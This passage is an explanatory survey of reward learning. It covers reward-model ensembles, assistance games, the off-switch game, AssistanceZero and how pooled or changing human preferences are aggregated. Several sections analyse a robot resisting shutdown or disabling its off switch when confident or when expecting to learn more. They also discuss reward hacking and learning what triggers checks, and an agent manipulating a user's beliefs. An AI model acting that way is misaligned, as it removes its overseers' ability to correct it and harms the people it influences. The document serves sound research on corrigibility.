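Another remedy is to train several reward models and use their average or lowest score. Ideally the models agree on behaviour that people have judged often and disagree on unfamiliar behaviour, which then scores poorly. Using the lowest score is worst-case planning over a handful of candidate rewards, the approach that kept Alice's robot off the lava. The agent therefore acts under uncertainty as it does in inverse reward design, but the candidates come from fitting human comparisons several times instead of from asking why a designer chose a particular reward.

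In a more careful version, Zhu and colleagues consider every set of weights within a statistical margin of error around the estimate and choose the policy that does best under the least favourable one. In their four-option example, the regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. The general guarantee requires comparisons that cover the features of the best policy. Like the cautious planner in Lavaland, the method needs a reference point, and Zhu and colleagues also suggest using the most common features in the data.

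The evidence from language models is mixed. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) studied ensembles in an artificial set-up like that of Gao and colleagues. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used the same kind of set-up and found that averaging reward models from successive rounds of training was not much better than using only the latest one. Averaging and taking the minimum both worked much better when the reward models had 160 million parameters instead of 70 million.

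In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a policy trained on the minimum of two reward models from different families did worse than one trained on a single reward model. Judges preferred its answers to those of the starting model 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% for the single-model policy. An ensemble protects against errors that its members don't share. Here neither member could verify facts, and when both overrate an answer, the minimum of their scores is still too high.

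### Fresh feedback on new behaviour

The most direct response to missing data is to collect more from the agent's current policy. When Christiano and colleagues relied on early comparisons alone, their Pong agent never tried to score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) adds that a reward model can be accurate on other models' responses but inaccurate on those of the policy being trained, and that such a reward model trains the policy poorly and tends to cause reward hacking.

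Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds of collecting comparisons, retraining the reward model and optimising the policy again. In the first round, strong optimisation drove the gold reward below zero. By the fourth, it stayed positive at the same distance from the reference policy. Keeping the comparisons from every round worked best, as did restarting the policy from the reference each time, since policies that had over-optimised badly seldom recovered. The gains diminished after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four.

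Collecting fresh feedback resembles the methods in which a robot chooses environments or questions to learn more about its designer's reward, except that the policy's own behaviour determines what people judge next. Developers can also build checks into training. Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy score with the gold reward on a random share of responses and penalised those whose proxy score was too far above it. Without checks, judges preferred the trained policy 66.6% of the time. With the expected penalty held constant, checking 20% of responses with small penalties raised this to 71.4%, while checking 2% with penalties ten times as large raised it only to 67.2%.

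Their gold reward stands for an assessment that developers can trust, and an evaluator with a silent log has no such assessment. More comparisons of silent logs would only teach the agent more precisely what looks good. Checks that follow a predictable rule may also teach it what triggers a check. When Wang and colleagues checked only responses on which two reward models disagreed by more than a set amount, 3.7% more responses than expected fell just below that threshold, compared with 0.1% under random checks, though the difference could be due to chance. Højmark and colleagues expect more varied training to be an unreliable fix for a reward-seeking model, because a model that predicts its grader well will also score highly on the new cases.

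## Assistance games: an agent that stays uncertain about the objective

Penalties and new feedback limit the damage an agent can do with a learned reward, but the agent still treats that reward as its objective. In an assistance game, the agent's objective is the person's true reward. The agent never observes this reward, so it treats the person's actions as evidence about it throughout their interaction.

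### One reward that only the human knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a game between a human and a robot. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule for how the state changes after both have acted, and a discount factor. The reward at each step is

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the two players' actions, and θ is a parameter that fixes what the human wants. At the start, chance draws θ and the first state from a prior that both players know. Only the human sees θ. Both players then observe each other's actions and receive the same reward at every step.

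The proposal was a response to a simpler plan. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes a naive version that people in the field discussed at the time, which was to gather a huge record of human behaviour, use inverse reinforcement learning to recover a reward for human values, and train an AI system to maximise that reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in plans of this kind. The first, which is easy to fix, is that a robot that watches someone's morning routine and adopts their reward as its own will learn to want coffee for itself, when it should want the person to have coffee. The harder flaw is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person does the task without trying to teach the robot. Someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows the robot where the spare beans are or what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long.

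The best pair of policies for the human and the robot can be very hard to compute in games where both players have private information. In an assistance game, the human's only private information is θ, so the robot needs to remember only the current state and its posterior over θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) uses the human's full information to reduce the computation by an exponential factor, and does not require the human to be rational.

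### Why a good teacher is not an expert demonstrator

An example from the original paper shows how sharing a reward changes the human's behaviour. A person wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ, which is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person goes first and can make two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1. A robot that expects such an expert concludes that θ is below 0.5, uses the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's choice loses 0.02 in the demonstration but adds 4.1 to the value of what the robot makes.

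Making one of each gives a total reward of 1 + 50 = 51, while making two staples gives (2 + 90)(1 − θ). One of each is therefore better than two staples when θ exceeds 41/92, or about 0.446, and by symmetry it remains the best choice up to 51/92, or about 0.554. An expert working alone would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. For any other θ in this range, the person's best response to a robot that expects expert demonstrations is to make one of each, even though an expert working alone would not.

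Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly generated reward functions. The expert went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, which taught the robot little about the rest of the map. An instructive demonstrator also visited other rewarding areas, and the robot ended with lower regret. Both demonstrators were programs that knew which algorithm the robot was running. Real users can only guess the algorithm, but the result suggests that experienced users will start to teach, even if the designer assumed they wouldn't.

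A robot can learn less from a person's actions if it doesn't expect the person to be teaching it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when a person acts as if the robot were absent, one action can leave the robot far from certain of the true goal, even if the person never makes a mistake. For example, the owner's detour round the side table left the robot only two thirds sure that the vase mattered, because an indifferent owner was equally likely to take either route. An indifferent owner who knows the robot is watching can take the shortcut on purpose to show that the vase doesn't matter. If the robot expects this, it can be certain after seeing a detour that the vase matters.

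The optimal pair of policies only works if the human and the robot follow the same convention, and nobody can program the human to follow it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the pair assumes perfect coordination in advance. Later systems mostly fix a model of the human and look for the robot's best response to it, so they again depend on a human model.

The game also assumes that the person knows θ. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) relaxes this assumption by having the robot help someone who is still learning which options they like through the rewards they receive.

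### Questions at the right time

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) compares assistance with methods that learn a reward in one phase and act on it in the next. In its example, a robot has to bake a pie for someone who is at work and hasn't said which filling they want. The robot can make the crust now, since every pie needs one, and ask about the filling later. A robot that must learn the reward before acting can't use the waiting time to make the crust.

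The robot also has no reason to ask about things that may never matter. Unless some of the ingredients have gone bad, it doesn't need to know how the person likes to dispose of spoiled food. If the person comes home and starts chopping apples, it can skip the question about the filling.

None of these behaviours needs a special rule. Making the crust keeps every pie possible, and a planner that accounts for future evidence will assign value to keeping those options open. The planners described earlier, which averaged over rewards, could not do this because they chose a whole trajectory as though no more evidence would arrive.

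### The off-switch game

The same reasoning applies to being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a single decision by a robot considering an action whose value to the human is U. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

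Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −15 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields an average of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 0, the same as switching off. A human who judges perfectly allows the good action and stops the bad one, so deferring to the human yields an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The theorem says that deferring to a perfect judge is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Its advantage over the next best choice is

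min(E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0))

Here both terms are 6. If the robot were 99% sure the action was good, the second term would fall to 0.01 × 15 = 0.15. The robot would then stop asking if the delay lowered the payoff by more than 0.15.

Waiting benefits the robot only if the switch press depends on what the action is worth. A robot that is 80% sure of the good outcome expects 5 from acting. If lightning tripped the switch 20% of the time, whatever the action was worth, waiting would yield only 4, and the robot would gain by protecting the switch from lightning. Soares and colleagues had earlier tried to adjust an agent's utility function so that it would accept being switched off, but at best they produced an agent that was indifferent between disabling the switch and pressing it itself. An uncertain robot, by contrast, has a reason to leave the switch under human control.

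### Deferring to someone who makes mistakes

A judge who errs 20% of the time stops a fifth of the good actions and allows a fifth of the bad ones. In the first example, deferring then yields

0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 15 = 4.8 − 1.2 = 3.6

This is still better than 0. But that example favours deference as much as possible, because the robot starts out indifferent between acting and switching off. A robot certain that the action is worth +10 gets 10 by acting and only 8 by deferring.

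| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Switch off | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to a judge who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −10 | 0 | 2 | −0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3.6 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0 | 8 | 5.8 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 0 | 9 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 |

With the fallible judge, the robot defers only if its probability lies between about 27% and 86%. It switches itself off below that range and goes ahead without permission above it.

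Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of the human's reward will defer only if the human is perfectly rational. (Equation 4 in their paper has its two cases the wrong way round. For the robot in the last row it gives an advantage of +8 for deferring, while their general formula gives the correct −2.) They also analyse a Boltzmann-rational human. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of deferring is

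σ² · E[dπ/dU] − |μ| · P(correction)

where π is the probability that the human allows the action. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's decision follows the action's value. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the human's corrections were random.

A robot is sometimes right to refuse to be switched off. For example, if a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, a big red off switch within the child's reach would be irresponsible. But a robot that is confident in a mistaken objective reasons the same way and treats a competent adult like the toddler.

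Designers can't solve this by making the robot doubt everything. Suppose an action has a 99% chance of being good, but the designer has made the robot believe the chance is 60%. The robot defers to the fallible judge and produces an average value of 7.89, when acting would have produced 9.75. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

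*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where the human first sends the robot information about their preferences. If the human is not fully rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty is not enough by itself, as the row for 0.9 shows.

### When the prior or the human model is wrong

Uncertainty about the objective keeps the robot deferring reliably only if the rewards it considers include what the owner cares about. Suppose the cleaning robot has no feature for vases, so the shortcut is worth +10 under every reward it can represent. When the owner runs for the off switch, the robot can only conclude that the owner has made a mistake. It compares 10 with 8 and disables the switch. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs scenarios in which programmers' errors in the reward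 function remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command in this way. A wrong model of the owner can also make the robot stop deferring too soon. If the owner errs 5% of the time but the robot believes the rate is 20%, it stops deferring at 86% confidence instead of 97%.

This is a serious objection, because people want an off switch precisely for cases where the designers have made a mistake. Carey argues that obedience to shutdown should rest on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified module instead of an entire prior. But he also finds difficulties with simple ways of doing this.

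In the experiments in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), a robot whose reward model lacked relevant features was less obedient than it should have been. A robot with extra, irrelevant features was more obedient and still produced more value than one that obeyed blindly. So a designer who is unsure which features matter should err toward including too many. The paper also describes a way for the robot to detect missing features. A robot that infers the reward that best fits the person's orders should nearly always obey the first order, because no earlier orders conflict with it. If it would disobey that order, its features probably can't express what the person wants, and it should default to obeying.

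Both remedies make failure less likely, but neither covers every case. The test works only if the first order exposes the missing feature, but a robot without a vase feature may obey sensible orders for months before a vase becomes relevant.

### Fully updated deference

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, objects that a robot's deference would not last, even if the robot started out very uncertain about the objective. The robot defers because the human knows something it doesn't. Once it has learned everything it can from watching people, it has no further reason to defer, and it optimises whatever it believes the objective to be. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a plain-language account of the dispute, presents this objection as a reply to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the Berkeley group led by Stuart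 Russell that developed assistance games.

The off-switch game leaves out the option of disabling the switch, studying the owner, and then deciding. If the robot expects to misjudge the action with probability e after studying the owner, this option is worth 6 − 12e in the first example. With e = 5%, that is 5.4, more than the 3.6 it would get from deferring to an owner who errs 20% of the time. Expecting to learn is therefore enough to make the robot resist being switched off now, even if it has learned nothing yet. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged that the human's decision is the only source of information about the reward in their game, and that a robot with other sources might disable the switch and use those.

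If the robot's prior and human model are good, this may be harmless, since a robot that really does judge better than its owner will serve the owner well. The objection matters when the prior or the human model is wrong in a way that evidence can't correct. In the 2022 account's example, an AI system has decided to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. That uncertainty gives it a reason to ask people about colours but no reason to stop making paperclips.

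For the robot to defer, the candidate rewards must also conflict so sharply that no compromise does well. In the office-supply example, suppose the person values either only paperclips or only staples, with equal probability. The robot can make 50 of each and earn 50 either way. If the person switches it off and does the work alone, they make only two items, so even a very uncertain robot would keep running.

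Having the robot believe that human behaviour reveals nothing about the reward would preserve its uncertainty, but it would also remove its reason to obey the off switch. Pressing the switch is itself human behaviour, so the robot would learn nothing from it and would go back to averaging over its candidate rewards. If behaviour is informative enough to make the switch worth obeying, the robot can also keep learning from it in other ways.

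A better reply is that the robot can share what it learns. In the numerical example, the robot prefers its own judgement because it expects to err 5% of the time and the owner 20%. If it can explain the risk to the vase well enough to bring the owner's error down to 5%, it gains nothing by bypassing the owner. Disabling a switch also tends to end the owner's cooperation, and with it the evidence the robot relied on. These are good reasons to expect deference while the robot still has much to learn and depends on people to learn it. They are much weaker for a system that is far more capable than its owner and sure that explanation is a waste of time. The safety of the arrangement then depends on the prior, which was the starting point of Carey's objection.

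### A test in Minecraft

Before 2025, researchers had solved assistance games only in small worlds with around ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tried a much larger world, where a person builds a house in a version of the block-building game Minecraft and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each with one of ten block types, and has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Placing or breaking a block correctly gives both players +1, and a wrong move gives them −1.

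Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, did badly. The assistant didn't yet know the plan and usually put blocks in the wrong place, so it first learned to build almost nothing. The best version built 7% of the house. That version also rewarded the assistant only for its own moves, which Laidlaw and colleagues warn could be dangerous, because the assistant may get more reward by keeping the person from working.

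AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. This search depends on estimates of each move's value and what will happen next, both of which depend on the hidden plan in an assistance game. AssistanceZero therefore searches using a neural network's predictions of the block at each position and the person's next action. With the same simulated human, this assistant built 27% of the house and cut the human's block moves from 200 to 158.

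Laidlaw and colleagues also had to choose a model of human behaviour, so they compared eight models with recordings of five people building houses. A model trained by reinforcement learning to approximate Boltzmann rationality predicted people's actions very poorly and finished 99% of a house in ten minutes, while the people finished 80%. Models that imitated the recordings predicted actions best but built too slowly, finishing 41%. The most useful model combined imitation with planning and finished 75%. The researchers used it to train the final assistant, which they compared with two others based on how developers train language models.

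| Assistant | House completed | Block moves by the simulated human | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human's next moves, like code completion | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| The same, then trained to imitate an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. Participants needed significantly fewer block moves with AssistanceZero than when working alone. They particularly liked how it responded to corrections. For example, after it built a wall too high and the participant broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the other extra blocks.

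The experiment is good evidence that an agent can plan under uncertainty about an enormous number of goals, which many researchers had thought impractical. It is weaker as a comparison with current methods, because the imitator had only nine recorded expert sessions to learn from and the experiment did not include a full version of reinforcement learning from human feedback. That method usually compares single responses, which makes little sense when most moves are steps to the left or right. The experiment also left out the problem of specification, because the researchers knew every plan during training and scored the assistant against it, so the true reward was always among the candidates. They did not test what the assistant would do if the person wanted something other than a house or tried to turn the assistant off.

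### Language models as assistants

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how the approach might work for language models. Messages would be the actions, and a written task description would serve as θ. One language model would act as the user, and another, with access to the description, would judge the result at the end of the conversation. Fooling the user would not raise the assistant's score, because the judge would have the task description. The assistant would also have a reason to ask questions. The judge's score is still a proxy, though, and an assistant could learn to exploit it, as with any proxy.

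Even with a flawless judge, training might not produce the right kind of agent, as in the CoinRun experiment. One part of AssistanceZero explicitly predicts the goal, and its search uses those predictions. But a language model trained in a simulated assistance game might learn habits that score well in the game, such as asking two questions before starting work, without being uncertain about what the user wants.

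The off-switch game predicts that a confidently wrong assistant will not defer, and tests of existing models give some reason for concern. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) measured how much assistants reduced their uncertainty through conversation before committing to a task. Models in the GPT-5.4 family, since superseded, took one to three turns and gained almost no information. Qwen3.5 models took six to eight turns and gained considerably more. Larger models were better at identifying the right task but not reliably better at detecting their own errors. On a set of computer-terminal tasks, the share of confidently wrong commitments rose from 4.8% for the Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters to 17.9% for the one with 397 billion.

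*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) represents the assistant's uncertainty explicitly as a set of possible intentions in plain language. The assistant chooses clarifying questions by how much it expects the answers to improve the outcome. Its model of the user deliberately differs from the simulated user in tests, which makes the tests fairer than most earlier ones. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, studies an assistant that interacts with the same person repeatedly and sees only that person's actions. It gives the first efficient algorithms with a proven limit on how far the pair falls short of the best joint policies they could have used.

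### Russell's view in 2026

Stuart Russell, who worked on both the original game and AssistanceZero, gave an interview to The Information in October 2026, a week after OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), InternetUA's Ukrainian account of the interview, reports that he regrets introducing the term "alignment" in 2014. He says people take it to mean building machines that know exactly what humans want, which he considers unattainable. He also rejects the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run. In what he calls the standard model of AI, a person states a goal and the machine pursues it. He says this worked in laboratories, where robots could do little, but he expects it to fail for powerful systems in the real world.

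A month later, in an interview reported in Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), he again proposed designing AI systems to remain uncertain about their goals. If an agent can never know perfectly what people want, a well-designed one should always have something left to learn, and so some reason to defer. This answers the objection about full updating only if the agent accurately estimates how much it doesn't know. Russell also wants governments to certify models before release, as they do airliners. He said, too, that a system should put humanity's interests before the individual user's when it lacks information, which goes beyond a game with a single human and a single θ.

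## Whether there is one stable preference to learn

An assistance game has one human, whose preferences θ never change. Other reward learning methods make much the same assumption when they fit a single reward to all their data. But the comparisons used to train language models come from many people who disagree, and people's preferences change over time, sometimes because of the agent.

### Counting people and weighing preferences

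Suppose 60% of people value answer X at 1 and answer Y at 0, while the other 40% value X at 0 and Y at 10. If everyone picks the answer they prefer, X wins 60% of the comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to them scores X higher than Y by ln(0.6 / 0.4), about 0.41. But Y has the higher average value, 0.4 × 10 = 4 compared with 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for X, assuming that one person's 10 is comparable with another's 1.

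More comparisons wouldn't help, because every vote would be the same if Y's supporters valued it at 1 instead of 10, even though X would then have the higher average value, 0.6 to 0.4. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that no method using such comparisons alone can always recover the ranking by average value.

As with a single person, mistakes could supply some of the missing information. If everyone followed the Boltzmann model with β = 1, X's lukewarm supporters would pick Y 27% of the time and Y's supporters would almost never pick X, so X would win only 44% of the comparisons. But a developer rarely knows β.

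Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who is answering or which criterion they have in mind. In their main illustration, a chatbot advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to leave it out, which slightly helps the majority but seriously harms students who need the money. Giving more weight to strong preferences would fix this case, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

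### The voting rule that comparison learning follows

Given unlimited data and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when every answer y satisfies

average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average share of people who prefer y to z

where both averages run over the answers z that people might compare with y. The left side rises with r(y), so the answers with the highest average share get the highest scores. This is the Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century. It also explains why uneven attention put B above A in Xing's example, since A won 60% of its comparisons on average and B won 64%.

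Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this ranking matches the ranking by average value if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. The opening example does not meet this condition, because opinions of Y vary far more than opinions of X.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that the Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. That may suit a general-purpose assistant, though critics say the rule rewards blandness. Many developers first reduce the votes on each pair of answers to a majority verdict, and training then follows Copeland's rule instead, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win.

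The Borda count is also sensitive to near-copies. Suppose the language model that writes the answers also produces Y′, a paraphrase of Y that everyone finds slightly worse. Now 60% of people rank the answers X, Y, Y′, and 40% rank them Y, Y′, X. X still wins 60% of its comparisons. Y wins 40% against X and 100% against Y′, an average of 70%, so Y moves into first place even though nobody has changed their mind about X or Y. Language models produce many paraphrases, so the ranking can depend on how often each answer happens to appear. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites a reweighted Bradley-Terry loss that is robust to near-copies.

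### Majority cycles

Sometimes no single reward can match the majority's preferences, even when each voter's own ranking is consistent. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options. Four voters rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. A beats B by 12 votes to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. A reward that agreed with every majority would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible.

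| Voting rule | Method | Ranking | Majorities it overrules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second | C, B, A | B over C, A over B |
| Instant runoff | Repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places | A, B, C | C over A |
| Ranked pairs | Ignores the narrowest majority in the cycle | B, C, A | A over B |

Each rule picks a different winner, and more data would not show which is right. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this kind of difficulty is unavoidable. Suppose a rule accepts any set of individual rankings of three or more options, always produces a consistent collective ranking and respects unanimous preferences. If its ranking of A and B also depends only on how people rank A against B, then one person's preferences always prevail. The Borda count avoids this by not meeting the last condition, which is why adding a paraphrase of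 Y could change the order of X and Y.

Another approach is to avoid using a single score. Halpern and colleagues describe Nash learning from human feedback, which trains directly on pairwise preferences to find a policy that no other policy beats on average. With these 23 voters, that policy gives answer A 27% of the time, B 64%, and C, the Borda winner, only 9%.

### Overruling everyone

A learned reward can even contradict a preference that everybody shares. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features and set two conditions. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the learned reward does too. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some available reward agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, the learned reward must rank the answers the same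 way. They prove that the Bradley-Terry loss and other standard convex losses violate both conditions, even when the developer has everyone's complete ranking.

Their proof can be illustrated with answers that vary in detail and warmth. A long answer scores 2 for detail and 1 for warmth, a medium one 1 and 1, and a short one 0 and 0. 60% of judges prefer longer answers and 40% prefer shorter ones. Each answer also has a near-copy with slightly less detail, and the short answer's copy is slightly warmer. Everyone prefers that copy to the original short answer, the majority because they care a lot about warmth and the minority because they dislike detail. But the comparisons between long, medium and short answers have the most influence on the fitted weights, and the weights that match them best are close to 0.27 for detail and 0 for warmth. Under those weights, the short answer's copy scores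 lower than the original.

The violation of Pareto optimality happens because the set of available rewards is limited. If training could assign any score to each answer, it would follow the Borda count, which never overrules a unanimous preference. A neural network that learns its features along with the weights lies somewhere between these cases, so the theorem gives reason for concern about current reward models but doesn't establish how often they fail.

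Ge and colleagues also construct a method that satisfies both conditions. To fill first place, it takes the answers that some choice of weights could rank first without contradicting a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the most head-to-head wins. It fills the remaining places in the same way. They present the method as a theoretical result and did not aim to outperform existing methods. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a later algorithm that violates the two conditions less often than Bradley-Terry on synthetic and real data, including data with majority cycles. Making it efficient for large numbers of answers remains an open problem.

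### Handling disagreement openly

Developers who train on pooled comparisons have chosen a voting rule, whether or not they meant to. Conitzer and colleagues propose making that choice explicit. In one version, a panel ranks the same set of answers, and the developer combines the rankings using a chosen rule before training the reward model on the result. In another, a model predicts how people with different characteristics would rate each answer, and the developer combines the predicted ratings for a representative sample of everyone the system affects.

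Ratings can express how much people care, but they also give people a reason to exaggerate. Suppose two people rate an answer 6 out of 10, and a third thinks it deserves a 3. If all three report honestly, the average is 5. By reporting 0 instead, the third person pulls the average down to 4, closer to their view. The median removes this incentive, since it stays at 6 either way. However, the median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. In the opening example, X has a median value of 1 and Y a median of 0, so X wins again.

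Siththaranjan and colleagues try to detect disagreement before anyone resolves it. Their reward model outputs a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one. They tested it on a dataset in which annotators had judged half the pairs of answers for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness, with no labels to distinguish the two halves. On jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into responding harmfully, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful response higher 25.1% of the time. Penalising answers with a wide range of scores reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

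The researchers scored existing responses and did not train a chatbot on the new reward. The penalty also disadvantages minorities with strong preferences. It is useful against jailbreaks, where disagreement is a sign of danger, but it would rank information about the Pell Grant even lower.

Conitzer and colleagues also consider building several AI systems for people with different preferences, which would avoid forcing one ranking on everyone. But systems with different goals may come into conflict, and a national government may need a single system for all its citizens.

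### Preferences that change

One person's preferences at different times can conflict as much as two people's do. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed θ with one that can change at every step, depending partly on the agent's actions. In its main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially values each showing at −100. A showing makes him believe the theories and value the next one at +100, but if the system then does nothing, he returns to his original preferences.

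| Whose reward counts | What the agent does | The cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | Leaves a sceptical Bob alone | If Bob starts as a believer, it keeps him one, even if he would have changed his mind |
| Bob at the end | Converts him at once | Any influence is acceptable if it wins him over |
| Bob at each moment | Converts him if it has at least three steps, since −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | An early objection counts for little against later approval |
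| Bob as he would have been without the agent | Leaves a sceptical Bob alone | It can't help anyone improve on how they would have developed anyway |

Carroll and colleagues illustrate another problem with serving the earlier self, using a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this wish encourages him until he becomes one. He then finds that he hates the life, which gives him a reward of −10 per step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his original self would have approved.

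Existing systems resemble some rows of the table. A recommender trained to maximise clicks over time counts the user's reward at each moment. A language model trained on human comparisons is closer to serving the later self, because people judge a response after it has affected them, so flattery and false confidence can be rewarded. These parallels are approximate, and the examples are too simple to show how much influence real systems have. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) observes that preference data do not update after deployment, so the model keeps optimising for old preferences while its users and society change. This has the same drawback as serving the earlier self, but for a whole society.

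Making the agent shortsighted is not a reliable solution either. An agent that plans only one step ahead won't work toward converting Bob, but it will show clickbait, which raises engagement now and erodes trust later. Carroll and colleagues' most cautious proposal lets the agent act only if every version of the person that the agent could bring about would be at least as satisfied as if the agent had done nothing. This protects Bob and Derek from what they themselves would consider harm, but in Bob's case and many others, the only policy that qualifies is to do nothing.

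Better inference would not solve the problem, because the agent in these examples already knows every version of Bob perfectly. Here the agent gains by changing the person, whereas in the earlier cases it gained by steering what it learned. The rewards also don't show which changes are legitimate. If the example involved piano lessons that Bob dreaded at first and came to love, instead of conspiracy theories, the rewards could be exactly the same, but many people would want the agent to persuade him. Telling the two cases apart requires judging what counts as a good way to change someone's mind. Carroll and colleagues take some comfort that people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to make that judgement.

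### Values that one number cannot represent

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* questions whether even one person at one time has preferences that a reward can represent. In one of its examples, a person chooses between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a prosperous one without political freedom. The person may prefer neither option and yet not consider them equal, since an extra $10 a month in one country would not make them prefer it. A single reward can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and one number must be higher than, lower than or equal to the other. A reward learner that saw the person hesitate would treat the options as equal, and could then choose one country over the other for an extra $10 a month.

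Rewards are also poorly suited to some goals that are easy to state. The standard kind, a Markov reward, depends only on the current state and action and sometimes the next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* considers tasks specified as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, and proves that each type includes some tasks that no Markov reward can express.

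A cleaning robot illustrates one of the proofs. Suppose it chooses whether to vacuum or stay quiet once in the morning and once in the evening. The owner is equally happy if it vacuums only in the morning, only in the evening or not at all, but doesn't want to hear it twice. If vacuuming only in the morning earns the same total reward as never vacuuming, then vacuuming in the morning must earn as much as staying quiet. The same holds for the evening. Vacuuming twice therefore earns the same total as the three acceptable policies, and no Markov reward can give it a lower total without also giving the acceptable policies different totals.

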